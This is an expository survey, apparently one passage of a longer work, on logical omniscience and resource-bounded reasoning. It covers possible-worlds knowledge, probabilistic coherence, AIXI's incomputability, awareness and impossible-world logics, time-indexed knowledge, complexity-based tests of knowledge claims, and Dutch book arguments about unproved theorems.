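# Resource-Bounded Reasoning and Logical Non-Omniscience in Models of AI Agents

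## What does it mean for an agent model to be logically omniscient?

An agent is logically omniscient if it knows, or is certain of, everything that follows logically from what it believes. Most formal models of rational agents in philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence assume this, often implicitly. Real reasoners have limited time and memory, and they hold many premises whose consequences they have never worked out. An agent is resource-bounded if its reasoning is limited by time, memory or the length of the proofs it can handle. Such an agent faces logical uncertainty, which means it can be unsure what follows from facts it already has, or what a known program will output.

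For example, suppose an agent knows a correct method for computing the digits of pi, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $2 if the digit in position $10^{100}$ is even. No computer could carry the method that far. The digits computed so far are even about as often as they are odd, so the ticket seems to be worth about $1, and 90 cents looks like a good price. Yet the method determines the digit, so whether the ticket is worth $2 or nothing already follows from what the agent knows.

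The statistician Leonard Savage saw that logical omniscience was a difficulty for his own theory of personal probability. He observes that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He asks whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would end in paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who discusses this passage, considers the problem entirely general.

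Writers on logical omniscience often conflate three assumptions. The first is closure, which means that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The second is coherence, which means that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, which give every logical truth probability 1. The third is that the agent takes the best available action without spending any time or money to find it. These assumptions come from different parts of the theory, and a model can drop one while keeping the others.

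### Closure, coherence and costless choice

Closure comes from the standard definition of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent knows a sentence if it is true in every possible world, or complete way things could be, that is compatible with the agent's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. A silent dog may be there too. Of the four combinations of hen and dog, the clucking rules out the two without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, but only one has a dog, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

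The formula $K\varphi$ ("the agent knows $\varphi$") is true at a world $w$ exactly when $\varphi$ is true at every world that the agent cannot tell apart from $w$. If $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, then $\psi$ is true at every world where $\varphi$ is true. So if the agent knows $\varphi$, then $\psi$ is also true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from $w$, which means the agent knows $\psi$. The definition does not require the agent to infer $\psi$ from $\varphi$. The agent also knows every tautology, because a tautology is true at every world.

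The pi bet is awkward for the framework because the digit in position $10^{100}$ has the same parity in every possible world, so no set of possible worlds can represent an agent that is unsure of the parity. Economists usually use Robert Aumann's version, in which knowledge applies to sets of worlds rather than to sentences, and it has the same limitation. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) describes an agent that must "know" two prime numbers because they follow from its information, even if it has no computer to find them with.

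Hintikka was aware of the gap from the start, and wrote that a person who knows $p$ "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly when the two are complicated. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it empty to define an agent's knowledge as whatever list of sentences it happens to have, because a bare list does not explain how or why anyone knows the things on it. People do know some easy consequences of what they know, but Aaronson sees no sharp line between what a person knows at once and what they could work out after serious thought.

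Coherence has its source in the axioms of probability. Applied to sentences, they require that no probability is negative, that every logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of the two probabilities when the sentences exclude each other. Suppose again that $\varphi$ entails $\psi$. Then $\psi$ is true in just two exclusive cases: $\varphi$ is true, or $\psi$ is true without $\varphi$. So

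$$P(\psi) = P(\varphi) + P(\psi \wedge \neg\varphi) \geq P(\varphi).$$

An agent that is certain of some axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem that follows from them. If it is certain of the axioms of arithmetic and of a definition of pi, it must assign a probability of 1 or 0 to the distant digit being even, and assigning one half would violate the rules of probability.

Probabilistic coherence resembles closure, but an agent can be coherent without its knowledge being closed. For example, an agent might "know" whatever it gives a probability above 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, it gives each ticket a 0.999 probability of losing, so it knows of each ticket that it will lose. It does not know that all of them will lose, which has probability 0, although this follows from the separate claims taken together.

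Coherence also does quiet work whenever an agent learns from evidence. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}.$$

The likelihood, $P(E \mid H)$, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To calculate it, an agent has to know what the hypothesis implies about the evidence. For example, a machine might print "even" or "odd" twenty times. One hypothesis is that it is printing the parity of successive digits of pi from position $10^{100}$ on, and the other is that it is tossing a fair coin. Each has a prior probability of one half. An omniscient agent compares the printout with the true digits. If all twenty match, its probability for the pi hypothesis rises above 0.999999, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. An agent that cannot compute the digits, and treats each as equally likely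 to be even or odd, has the same evidence and applies the same rule. But it gets the same likelihood from both hypotheses, so it stays at one half however long the printout runs.

Costless choice belongs to the theory of decision. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks each action $a$ by

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world and $U(a,s)$ measures how good the result of $a$ would be in state $s$. It then takes the action with the highest total. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* traces how this became the mainstream picture of rational choice in economics, first through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on games in 1947 and then through Savage's argument in 1954 that a rational person should behave as though beliefs were subjective probabilities. The formula has no term for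 the effort of evaluating it. An agent could have coherent probabilities and still need a week to compare a million actions, by which time the opportunity has gone. In the other direction, an agent could put the pi digit at one half, against the rules of coherence, and then pick the best ticket by that estimate instantly and for free.

### Programs, proofs and their limits

How far a real machine falls short of these assumptions depends on what programs can do. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program answers every instance correctly and always stops. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to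 check whether that program stops when run on its own text. If the answer is yes, D loops forever, and if it is no, D stops. When D is run on its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

The pi digit is decidable, since the method for finding it certainly stops, but the method is too slow. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and computer scientists treat this as a rough guide to what is feasible. For an input of $n = 100$ symbols, a program that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes $2^n$ needs more than $10^{30}$. The position $10^{100}$ can be written in 101 digits, but the usual methods for reaching that digit of pi take at least $10^{100}$ steps.

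A formal theory has a precise language, axioms that a program can recognise, and rules for deriving new sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a program can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. PA proves the correct value of every digit of pi, but whether a given sentence has a proof in PA is undecidable in general. A program that searches through all proofs in order will find one if it exists, but may search forever if it doesn't. Closure would require an agent that knows the axioms to report, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from them, and no program can do this.

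Since sentences and proofs can be coded as numbers, PA can also express claims about its own proofs. The notation $\Box\varphi$ abbreviates the sentence "PA proves $\varphi$". Whenever PA proves $\varphi$, it also proves $\Box\varphi$, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. But PA cannot in general prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, the principle that what PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it proves this only for those $\varphi$ that it also proves. Kurt Gödel had already shown that PA, if consistent, leaves some true sentences unproved, including $\neg\Box\bot$, the statement that PA never proves a contradiction. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, lists Gödel's result and the halting problem among the limits that would also apply to a superintelligence.

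### AIXI, the extreme case

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an agent, AIXI, that takes all these idealisations as far as they will go. As Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets it up, the agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $y_k$ and receives an input $x_k$, part of which is a numerical reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it treats every program as a hypothesis. It throws out the programs that would not have produced the inputs seen so far in response to its past actions. It weights the survivors by their length, so that shorter programs count for more, works out how much reward each possible policy would collect in each surviving environment, and takes the next action of the policy with the best weighted total:

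$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\; \max_{p\,:\,p(x_{<k})=y_{<k}y_k}\; \sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{<k})=x_{<k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V^{pq}_{km_k}.$$

Here $p$ is a policy that agrees with the agent's past actions, $q$ is an environment program that agrees with the agent's past inputs, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $V^{pq}_{km_k}$ is the total reward that $p$ earns in $q$ from the current cycle to a chosen horizon $m_k$. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 of its weight. The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which uses it only for prediction.

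AIXI is optimal in that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments with this weighting. As Genewein and colleagues point out, that does not make it the best agent in each one. Hutter gives a simple example of why no agent could be the best in every environment. In one environment, taking action 0 first leads to reward forever and taking action 1 first leads to none, and in another the two are swapped. Any agent that has to choose before it knows which environment it is in will do as badly as possible in one of them.

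The formula assumes that the agent knows what every program outputs, which is a very strong form of omniscience. The agent can be uncertain only about which program is its environment, not about what a program does. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, concede that AIXI and Bayesian optimality leave some aspects of reasoning "swept under the rug". They also use a digit of pi, the fiftieth, as an example of a bet that would require a theory of logical uncertainty.

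No machine could run AIXI. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and some of them compute forever without producing the next input. The agent would need to solve the halting problem to discard those, as *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) also notes. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. One obstacle is that no series of approximations can be relied on to reveal when two actions have exactly equal value, even though either action would do. Another is that, with an infinite horizon, the original definition of value counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing inputs, which adds another layer of incomputability. Leike and Hutter address these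 problems by accepting an action within some small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best and defining value recursively, step by step. The result is limit computable, but a machine still could not compute it outright. Hutter's own repair, AIXI*tl*, caps the length and running time of the programs that compete to choose the action.

AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of its environment, or represent a second agent of its own kind, because it considers only computable hypotheses and AIXI itself is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report a recent extension of the theory that addresses this by using a different class of environments.

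### Omniscience as an ideal

Since no machine can meet the assumption, its defenders have to explain its purpose. Hintikka first responded by keeping the logic and changing the terms used to interpret it. If $q$ follows from what a person knows, then $q$ is "defensible" for that person and its denial "indefensible", even if the person has never noticed the connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that this treats a proposition as defective when the limitation is in the thinker's capacities. Still, his proposal suggests a sensible reading, in which the logic describes what is implicit in an agent's information, whether or not the agent can extract it.

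Others take omniscience as a norm, an account of how agents ought to reason. The philosopher Audrey Yap, in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, prefers to treat the logic as descriptive and compares its perfect knowers to the idealised models of science. A physicist can learn something true about pendulums from a model that leaves out friction. The idealisation also has a practical advantage, because agents can fall short of omniscience in countless ways and a model of one may teach us little about the rest. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would like a more realistic model than standard Bayesianism, on which everything is instantly accessible to the agent, but one that doesn't depend on details of how the agent's mind is built. Schwarz is not sure that this is possible.

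The comparison with friction suggests testing whether the answer would change if the agent's deductions took time and computation. It would not change for Zoe and the hen, or for a doctor who combines one test result with the known frequency of a disease, because the deductions are trivial and all the interesting uncertainty is about the world. Omniscience is also harmless when the aim is an upper bound, such as the most that any agent could learn from a body of data. Genewein and colleagues mainly use AIXI for this purpose.

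In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella hold that assuming logical omniscience is a problem in many applications, though not in all. Cryptography may be the clearest case. In a common kind of code, the public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The product determines the primes, so in a possible-worlds model every eavesdropper who knows the public key also knows the primes. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are best, so a logically omniscient player who knows the rules also knows the best moves. The problem also arises when an agent must decide whether to run a program in its own place. A logically omniscient agent would know everything the program was going to do, but a resource-bounded agent must decide without knowing that, and it often wants the program because the program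 can work out things it cannot.

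## Can a logic of knowledge describe a reasoner who misses consequences?

Suppose someone knows that it is snowing ($p$) and that it is cold outside whenever it snows ($p \to q$). Rasmussen, who works on logics of step-by-step reasoning, asks whether this person thereby knows that it is cold outside ($q$). The person may never have put the two premises together. But on the possible-worlds definition, anyone who knows both premises also knows $q$, because $q$ is true in every world where both are true. Logicians have tried to describe reasoners who miss such consequences by changing what counts as knowing, and also by making inference take time.

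### Definitions that leave the conclusion out

The simplest change is to assign each world $w$ a set of sentences $C(w)$ and say that the agent knows $\varphi$ at $w$ exactly when $\varphi$ is in $C(w)$. For the snow-watcher, the set contains $p$ and $p \to q$ but not $q$. Every closure principle can fail, even the principle that an agent who knows "$p$ and $q$" also knows $p$, because the set can contain the first sentence without the second. The definition also gives the agent no way to infer anything. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, compare such an agent to a person who wins chess games by following written instructions without knowing the rules.

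Another approach keeps the rule that an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers, but lets it consider impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. An impossible world has its own list of true sentences, which may include $p$ and $p \to q$ but omit $q$. If the snow-watcher considers even one such world, she does not know $q$. When the lists are unrestricted, all the closure principles can fail again, and the agent knows only the sentences that appear on every list.

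The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, added a condition of awareness: an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. In the version that became standard, each world has a set $A(w)$ of sentences the agent is aware of, and

$$K\varphi \text{ is true at } w \iff \varphi \text{ is true at every world the agent considers, and } \varphi \in A(w).$$

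The snow-watcher considers only worlds where it is cold, so she knows $q$ implicitly. She does not know it explicitly because $q$ is not in her awareness set. Closure fails whenever a consequence lies outside the awareness set. But an agent knows a consequence as soon as it becomes aware of it, however hard the consequence is to derive. For example, an eavesdropper who considered the sentence giving the two prime factors of a public key would know at once that the sentence was true.

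Awareness no longer explains how the snow-watcher misses $q$ if an agent who is aware of a sentence must also be aware of all its parts. This requirement is natural, since someone who understands "if it snows, it is cold" presumably understands "it is cold". But it makes the snow-watcher aware of $q$ because she is aware of $p \to q$, so she knows $q$ after all. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, compute the awareness set from the agent's basic beliefs, so the modeller at least no longer has to write it by hand.

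Fagin and Halpern also proposed a logic in which an agent is a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. If the snow-watcher keeps $p$ in one cluster and $p \to q$ in another, she cannot combine them, so closure under conjunction and closure under known implication both fail. But she still believes everything that follows from either premise alone. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, consider this logic still too strong because it requires the agent to believe complicated tautologies.

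In the algorithmic approach, the agent has a program that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows $\varphi$ exactly when the program returns "Yes" for $\varphi$. The snow-watcher's program returns "Yes" for both premises and "?" for $q$. A program is sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers, and "No" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. The program alone determines which closure principles hold and what the agent can infer.

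Lists, impossible worlds, awareness sets and algorithms are equally flexible, despite their different motivations. Halpern and Pucella give the proof in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences, so no axiom about knowledge holds in all the models. The awareness version of the proof uses an agent that considers no worlds at all. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds it considers, and the awareness set alone determines what it knows. Some limits return if the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world, because everything it knows must be true together in that world. The snow-watcher can then fail to know $q$, but she cannot know $p$, $p \to q$ and $\neg q$ all at once.

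This flexibility is a weakness if the aim is to predict what a real program will answer. To model a theorem prover with a list, an awareness set or impossible worlds, a modeller must first find out which theorems it proves and then write them into the model. The model therefore records which theorems the program misses but does not explain why it misses them. The algorithmic approach can do better if the modeller supplies the program's code, but then the prediction comes from analysing the code, and the logic adds little.

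### The easy-inference dilemma

It is difficult to require an agent to make easy inferences while excusing it from hard ones, because hard inferences are made of easy ones. Suppose an agent knows some axioms, and whenever it knows $\varphi$ and $\varphi \to \psi$ it also knows $\psi$. Take a proof 10,000 lines long in which each line is one of these axioms or follows from two earlier lines by this rule. The agent knows the first line because it is an axiom. If it knows all the lines up to some point, it also knows the next one. So it knows the last line, however long the proof is.

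Artemov and Kuznets distinguish six forms of logical omniscience. Two of them, closure under conjunction and closure under known implication, require only a single step that any rational agent should be able to take. The others require the agent to recognise valid sentences, equivalences or implications, which might take a very long time. Artemov and Kuznets argue that, given an efficient way to decide which sentences are valid, the two groups differ only in the number of steps.

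The logician Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, repeats an earlier joke that logics without any closure allow for "complete idiots" who can't draw even the most elementary inferences. This is a problem because an agent that has to plan, or to predict what others will do, must be able to assume that they can reason a little. Duc thinks this is why designers of artificial agents kept using logics that assume omniscience, even though they knew the assumption was false.

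*Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, a section of Duc's doctoral thesis, concludes that no sharp line separates obvious inferences from difficult ones. It considers several candidates. One counts a truth as obvious if it has a proof of fewer than $n$ steps, but the number of steps depends on the proof system. Another allows only conclusions built from parts of the premises, but many of these are far from obvious.

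Models that use impossible worlds face the same difficulty. The agent becomes omniscient again if we exclude the blatantly impossible worlds, meaning every world where $p$ and $p \to q$ are true but $q$ is not, and require the rest to contain the logical axioms. Each remaining world then contains everything that can be proved from its contents. Bjerring observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that worlds where "anything goes" easily model agents with no logical ability, and that modelling competent but limited agents is much harder. In an earlier dissertation, Bjerring had concluded that a course between omniscience and a complete lack of logical ability is "hard, if not impossible" to find.

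### Missing concepts and missing calculations

Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019), in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience*, ask what must be true of any agent that knows something, simply because of what knowledge is and regardless of how well the agent can compute. They think knowledge must follow some logical rules, because nobody can know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late. But they also think knowledge is not closed under entailment, because a person can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing all the theorems.

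One proposal divides the content of a sentence into two parts, the set of worlds where it is true and its topic, or what it is about. The content of one sentence includes that of another if the first is true only in worlds where the second is true and the first's topic covers the second's. "Jones is horrendously late" includes "Jones is late", so no inference is needed to get from one to the other. "113 guests attended the ball" entails that the number of guests is prime, but it isn't about prime numbers, so one can know the first without knowing the second.

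Topic alone does not explain the snow-watcher's case, since "it is cold" is already part of the topic of "if it snows, it is cold". Her case better fits Hawke and colleagues' further explanation that knowledge can be fragmented, so that an agent has several pieces of knowledge but has not combined them.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) apply topics to ignorance in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*. They argue that ignorance is hyperintensional, so an agent can be ignorant of one sentence but not of a logically equivalent one. They adapt an example about William III of England, who could consider whether England could avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Let $r$ be "England can avoid war with France" and $s$ be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then $r$ is equivalent to "$r$, and either $s$ or not $s$", but William grasps only the first. In their logic, an agent is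 ignorant whether a sentence is true if the agent does not grasp its topic, or if the sentence is true in some of the worlds the agent considers and false in others.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo restate logical omniscience as the principle that an agent who is not ignorant of a sentence is not ignorant of any of its consequences. This principle fails for ignorance whether a sentence is true, even with ordinary possible worlds. An agent can rule out the contradiction "$p$ and not $p$", and so is not ignorant whether it is true, but every sentence follows from a contradiction, including those the agent is ignorant of. In the ordinary version, the agent is still never ignorant whether a tautology is true, and never ignorant of only one of two equivalent sentences, but adding topics removes both forms of omniscience.

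However, this logic still cannot describe the snow-watcher. If she isn't ignorant whether $p \to q$ is true, she grasps the topic of $q$. If $p$ and $p \to q$ are true in all the worlds she considers, so is $q$, and she is not ignorant whether it is cold. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) presents an awareness logic with a similar limit, because an agent aware of every proposition explicitly knows all that it implicitly knows. These logics do help to separate two reasons for missing a consequence. William lacks a concept, while a program trying to factor a large number has all the concepts it needs but has not finished the calculation.

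### Letting inference take time

Duc's answer to the dilemma is to keep all the inference rules and limit how often the agent can use them in a given time. The formula $K^x\varphi$ means that the agent knows $\varphi$ within $x$ units of time: if asked about $\varphi$, it can reliably reach the answer "yes" within that time. What it knows already is $K^0\varphi$. Duc's basic logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary logic and the arithmetic of addition. The main axiom is

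$$\exists x\, K^x\varphi \;\wedge\; \exists y\, K^y(\varphi \to \psi) \;\to\; \exists z\, K^z\psi,$$

so if the agent can reach both premises, it can reach the conclusion at some point. The other axiom is that anything the agent can work out in $x$ units of time it can also work out when it has longer. By the rule, the agent can eventually come to know every theorem of the logic.

The logic can describe the snow-watcher, because $K^0 p$ and $K^0(p \to q)$ can consistently be true while $K^0 q$ is false. The axiom then guarantees that $K^z q$ is true for some $z$. The agent can start out knowing nothing explicitly and still reach every consequence of its knowledge if it thinks for long enough. The 10,000-line proof is no longer a problem, because each step can take time and the agent may reach the last line long after the first.

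But a prediction about a program needs a value for $z$, which the axioms do not provide. Duc suggests taking it from complexity theory. If answering queries of length $l$ takes $f(l)$ steps, and the agent's speed gives a constant $c$, then the agent should have the answer within $c f(l)$ units of time. This yields a prediction, but as Klassen and colleagues point out, the user of the logic has to supply functions such as $f$. Without them, the logic does not distinguish perfect play at noughts and crosses from perfect play at chess, since the agent can eventually know both.

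More thinking may not always add knowledge. Hawke and colleagues describe Beth, who knows Theorem 1 because a trusted tutor told her it was true. A professor she also trusts has wrongly told her that Theorem 2 is true. She then works out that the two theorems are inconsistent. She could conclude that Theorem 2 is false, but she reasonably wonders whether the tutor was mistaken and stops believing Theorem 1, so she loses knowledge by reasoning. This is a good objection to Duc's axiom as a general account of knowledge, especially since Duc allows looking things up and asking experts as ways of coming to know. It has less force if the reasoner is a theorem prover that works from fixed axioms and never reconsiders them.

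Other logics represent the steps more directly. In active logic, an agent's beliefs grow over time as it reasons, so the snow-watcher can lack $q$ now and believe it later. Klassen and colleagues report a flaw in one version, where the agent believes every tautology from time 0. That version assigns beliefs to sets of possible situations, and all tautologies correspond to the same set, so an agent that believes one believes them all. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, also treat reasoning as a process, aiming to describe agents that are competent but not omniscient. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, combines impossible worlds with reasoning steps that use up resources.

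Klassen and colleagues make the most concrete proposal, a logic with numbered levels of belief. Level $k$ contains the sentences the agent can confirm with at most $k$ units of effort. Level 0 includes what the agent can read off its information after using known simple facts to eliminate alternatives. For $k$ above 0, a sentence is in level $k$ if it is in a lower level, or if there is some simple statement for which the sentence is in level $k-1$ both when the agent assumes the statement is true and when it assumes the statement is false. Roughly, $k$ is how deeply the agent may nest one split into cases inside another.

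On this account, the snow-watcher's conclusion that it is cold is in level 0. The sentence $p \to q$ leaves two alternatives, that it is not snowing or that it is cold, and $p$ eliminates the first. Now suppose an agent knows that it is raining or snowing, and that if it is raining or snowing, the match is off. This inference has the same form, but the agent does not know whether it is raining or snowing, and "the match is off" is not in level 0. It is in level 1, because the agent can suppose first that it is raining, then that it is not raining and so must be snowing, and conclude in both cases that the match is off.

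This shows a way past the dilemma. At level 0, an agent can follow a chain of implications between simple statements to any length without becoming omniscient, because eliminating alternatives does not by itself yield every consequence. If the agent's information is finite, every consequence appears at some level. For any fixed $k$, a program can check in polynomial time whether a sentence is in level $k$, provided the agent's information is in a suitable form. But the number of combinations to check can grow quickly with $k$. With 100 simple statements to choose from, a direct search might check $200^2 = 40{,}000$ combinations at level 2 and about $10^{23}$ at level 10.

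A program built to this specification should therefore confirm every sentence in level $k$ and no others, which can be tested. The levels would not predict the behaviour of a prover that searches differently, and Klassen and colleagues say that the levels have yet to be compared with human performance. Their agents also eventually derive everything from contradictory information and cannot reason about their own beliefs.

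Gathering evidence, like reasoning, can use up an agent's resources. *Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) labels each piece of evidence with the budgets that would be enough to obtain it, so that one can ask what an agent with a given budget can observe. These budgets are for acquiring evidence, which the snow-watcher already has.

### Knowledge measured by computation

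Artemov and Kuznets look for a test of whether a theory of knowledge assumes too much. They think that a claim to know something should be credible only if the agent could feasibly prove it. Let $A$ be a sentence of the theory that says an agent knows $F$, and let $|A|$ be its length. A theory passes the weak test if there is a polynomial $P$ such that, whenever the theory proves such an $A$,

$$F \text{ has a proof in the theory of size at most } P(|A|).$$

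It passes the strong test if a program can take any such $A$ and construct a proof of $F$ in polynomial time. The weak test requires only that a short proof exists.

The limit depends on the length of the claim to know $F$, not on the length of $F$. Artemov and Kuznets illustrate this with two theorems. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone prove it. But the computer proof of the four colour theorem includes a long formal record that another computer can check, so a machine can verify a claim to know the theorem if the claim contains this record.

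Standard logics of knowledge fail both tests unless some widely accepted assumptions in complexity theory are false. In these logics the claim $KF$ is only one symbol longer than $F$, so passing the weak test would require every valid sentence to have a proof whose size is polynomial in the sentence's length. A program could then verify any valid sentence of ordinary propositional logic by guessing a short proof and checking it, which would mean NP = co-NP. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a program can check quickly, and co-NP is the same for "no" answers. Passing the strong test would require a program that finds these proofs quickly. That would mean P = NP, so every problem whose solutions are quick to check would also be quick to solve.

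Artemov and Kuznets illustrate the need for such a test with an earlier logic by Duc, which has an operator for what an agent can know after some effort. They argue that this logic only moves omniscience from what the agent knows to what it can come to know. They turn to justification logic, where a knowledge claim includes a record of the reasons, so claims about hard theorems can be longer than claims about easy ones. The test is useful for evaluating a theory, but it does not show what a particular program knows. It also depends on how one measures size, and would be trivial if every proof counted as size 1.

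Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, prefers to start with knowing how. He takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that $43 \times 37 = 1591$ but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Aaronson explains the difference by treating each question as a member of an infinite family. People know a fast method for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them. On this view, knowing the answer to a question means having an efficient algorithm for questions of that kind and recognising that this question is one of them.

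An agent that can compute two functions efficiently can also compute one after the other. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham found axioms that avoid the same dilemma by allowing such combinations without letting the agent compute everything. They start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and allow the agent to feed the output of one function into another and to repeat a function within certain limits. They exclude exponentiation, because the result could take exponentially many digits to write down. The functions built this way are exactly those that a program can compute in polynomial time. So an agent can have every skill that follows from these axioms and still be unable to solve many problems.

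Aaronson raises several objections to the account. It must still explain how an agent learns which algorithms it has. It also does not determine which family of problems a question belongs to. Telling whether 432,150 is composite is hard for a person who treats it as an arbitrary large number, and easy for one who notices that it ends in 0. Finally, the account explains little about a single problem of fixed size. Perfect chess on an $n \times n$ board takes exponential time, but on the ordinary board it would take about $10^{60}$ steps, which is a constant and therefore counts as polynomial. Aaronson replies that huge constants seldom make the analysis misleading in practice, but he does not think that complexity theory has come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. Explaining why a particular chess program misses a winning move still requires counting the steps it can take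 before it must play.

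## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved?

A chess program that has to move before its search is finished needs to estimate which move is better. Knowing only that it has not yet found the best move does not help it choose. Probabilities are the obvious way to express such an estimate, but coherence requires every theorem to have probability 1, so a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of a theorem it has not yet proved. The usual argument for coherence is based on bets and is weaker for mathematical claims than for claims about the weather.

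### The Dutch book argument

The betting interpretation treats a degree of belief as a price. An agent that believes a sentence to degree 0.6 considers $60 fair for a ticket that pays $100 if the sentence is true, and will buy or sell the ticket at that price. If an agent assigns 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for a total of $120. Exactly one ticket pays $100, so the agent loses $20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that loses in every possible case is called a Dutch book. An agent is vulnerable to a Dutch book exactly when its prices violate the laws of probability.

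The argument also applies to a single theorem. In 1644 Marin Mersenne stated that $2^{67}-1$ was prime, but it equals $193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$, a factorization nobody published until 1903. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to the claim that the number is composite. A bookmaker pays the agent $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The agent loses $40 in every possible world, because the number is composite in all of them. It would lose money at any price below $100, so it is safe only if it assigns the claim probability 1.

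But the bookmaker who sells the rain tickets needs no information about the weather, and the agent could discover the guaranteed loss by adding two prices. The bookmaker who bets on $2^{67}-1$ can be sure of a profit only by knowing more mathematics than the agent. Someone who had already seen tomorrow's weather could make a sure profit from the agent in the same way, and nobody would call the agent irrational for being unsure about rain.

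The agent's own knowledge implies that the number is composite but does not imply rain, so a defender of coherence could treat the two cases differently. But working out the implication might take years. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds it absurd to treat the two kinds of ignorance so differently. He thinks it should be no more irrational to be ignorant of the first prime above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

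### Four ways to relax coherence

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that probabilities can change through thought alone. A chess player's probability that a position is won, for example, can change as the analysis goes deeper. Good's proposal relaxes the law that a sentence must be at least as probable as anything that entails it. In Garber's account of the idea, the law applies only once the agent has discovered the entailment. The agent must then assign the conclusion probability 1 given the premise and make its other beliefs as coherent as it can.

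Garber objects that this gives the agent very little guidance. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to a theory and 0.3 to a prediction, and then discovers that the theory entails the prediction. It could lower the theory to 0.3, raise the prediction to 0.5, or set both at 0.4. All three options are coherent, but the discovery counts against the theory only in the first and third.

In 1967 Hacking proposed a "slightly more realistic" theory, which keeps the laws of probability but changes the notion of possibility they use. A sentence is personally possible for an agent unless the agent knows it is false. It was personally possible for Mersenne that $2^{67}-1$ is prime, although this is logically impossible. Hacking relaxes the law that every logical truth has probability 1, and requires certainty only of sentences whose denial the agent knows to be false. He also limits what the bookmaker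 may know. An agent is at fault if it could lose for certain to a bookmaker who knows no more than it does, but not if the bookmaker would need a proof that the agent lacks.

This deals with the bet on $2^{67}-1$, but it excuses too much. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring quote the philosopher Ellery Eells, who observed that if the agent is unaware of an incoherence, the bookmaker must be unaware of it too. An agent would then count as rational as long as it didn't notice its own mistakes. Even the agent with the two rain tickets would be excused if it had never added up the prices. Hacking put no closure conditions on what an agent knows, because he feared that they would bring omniscience back.

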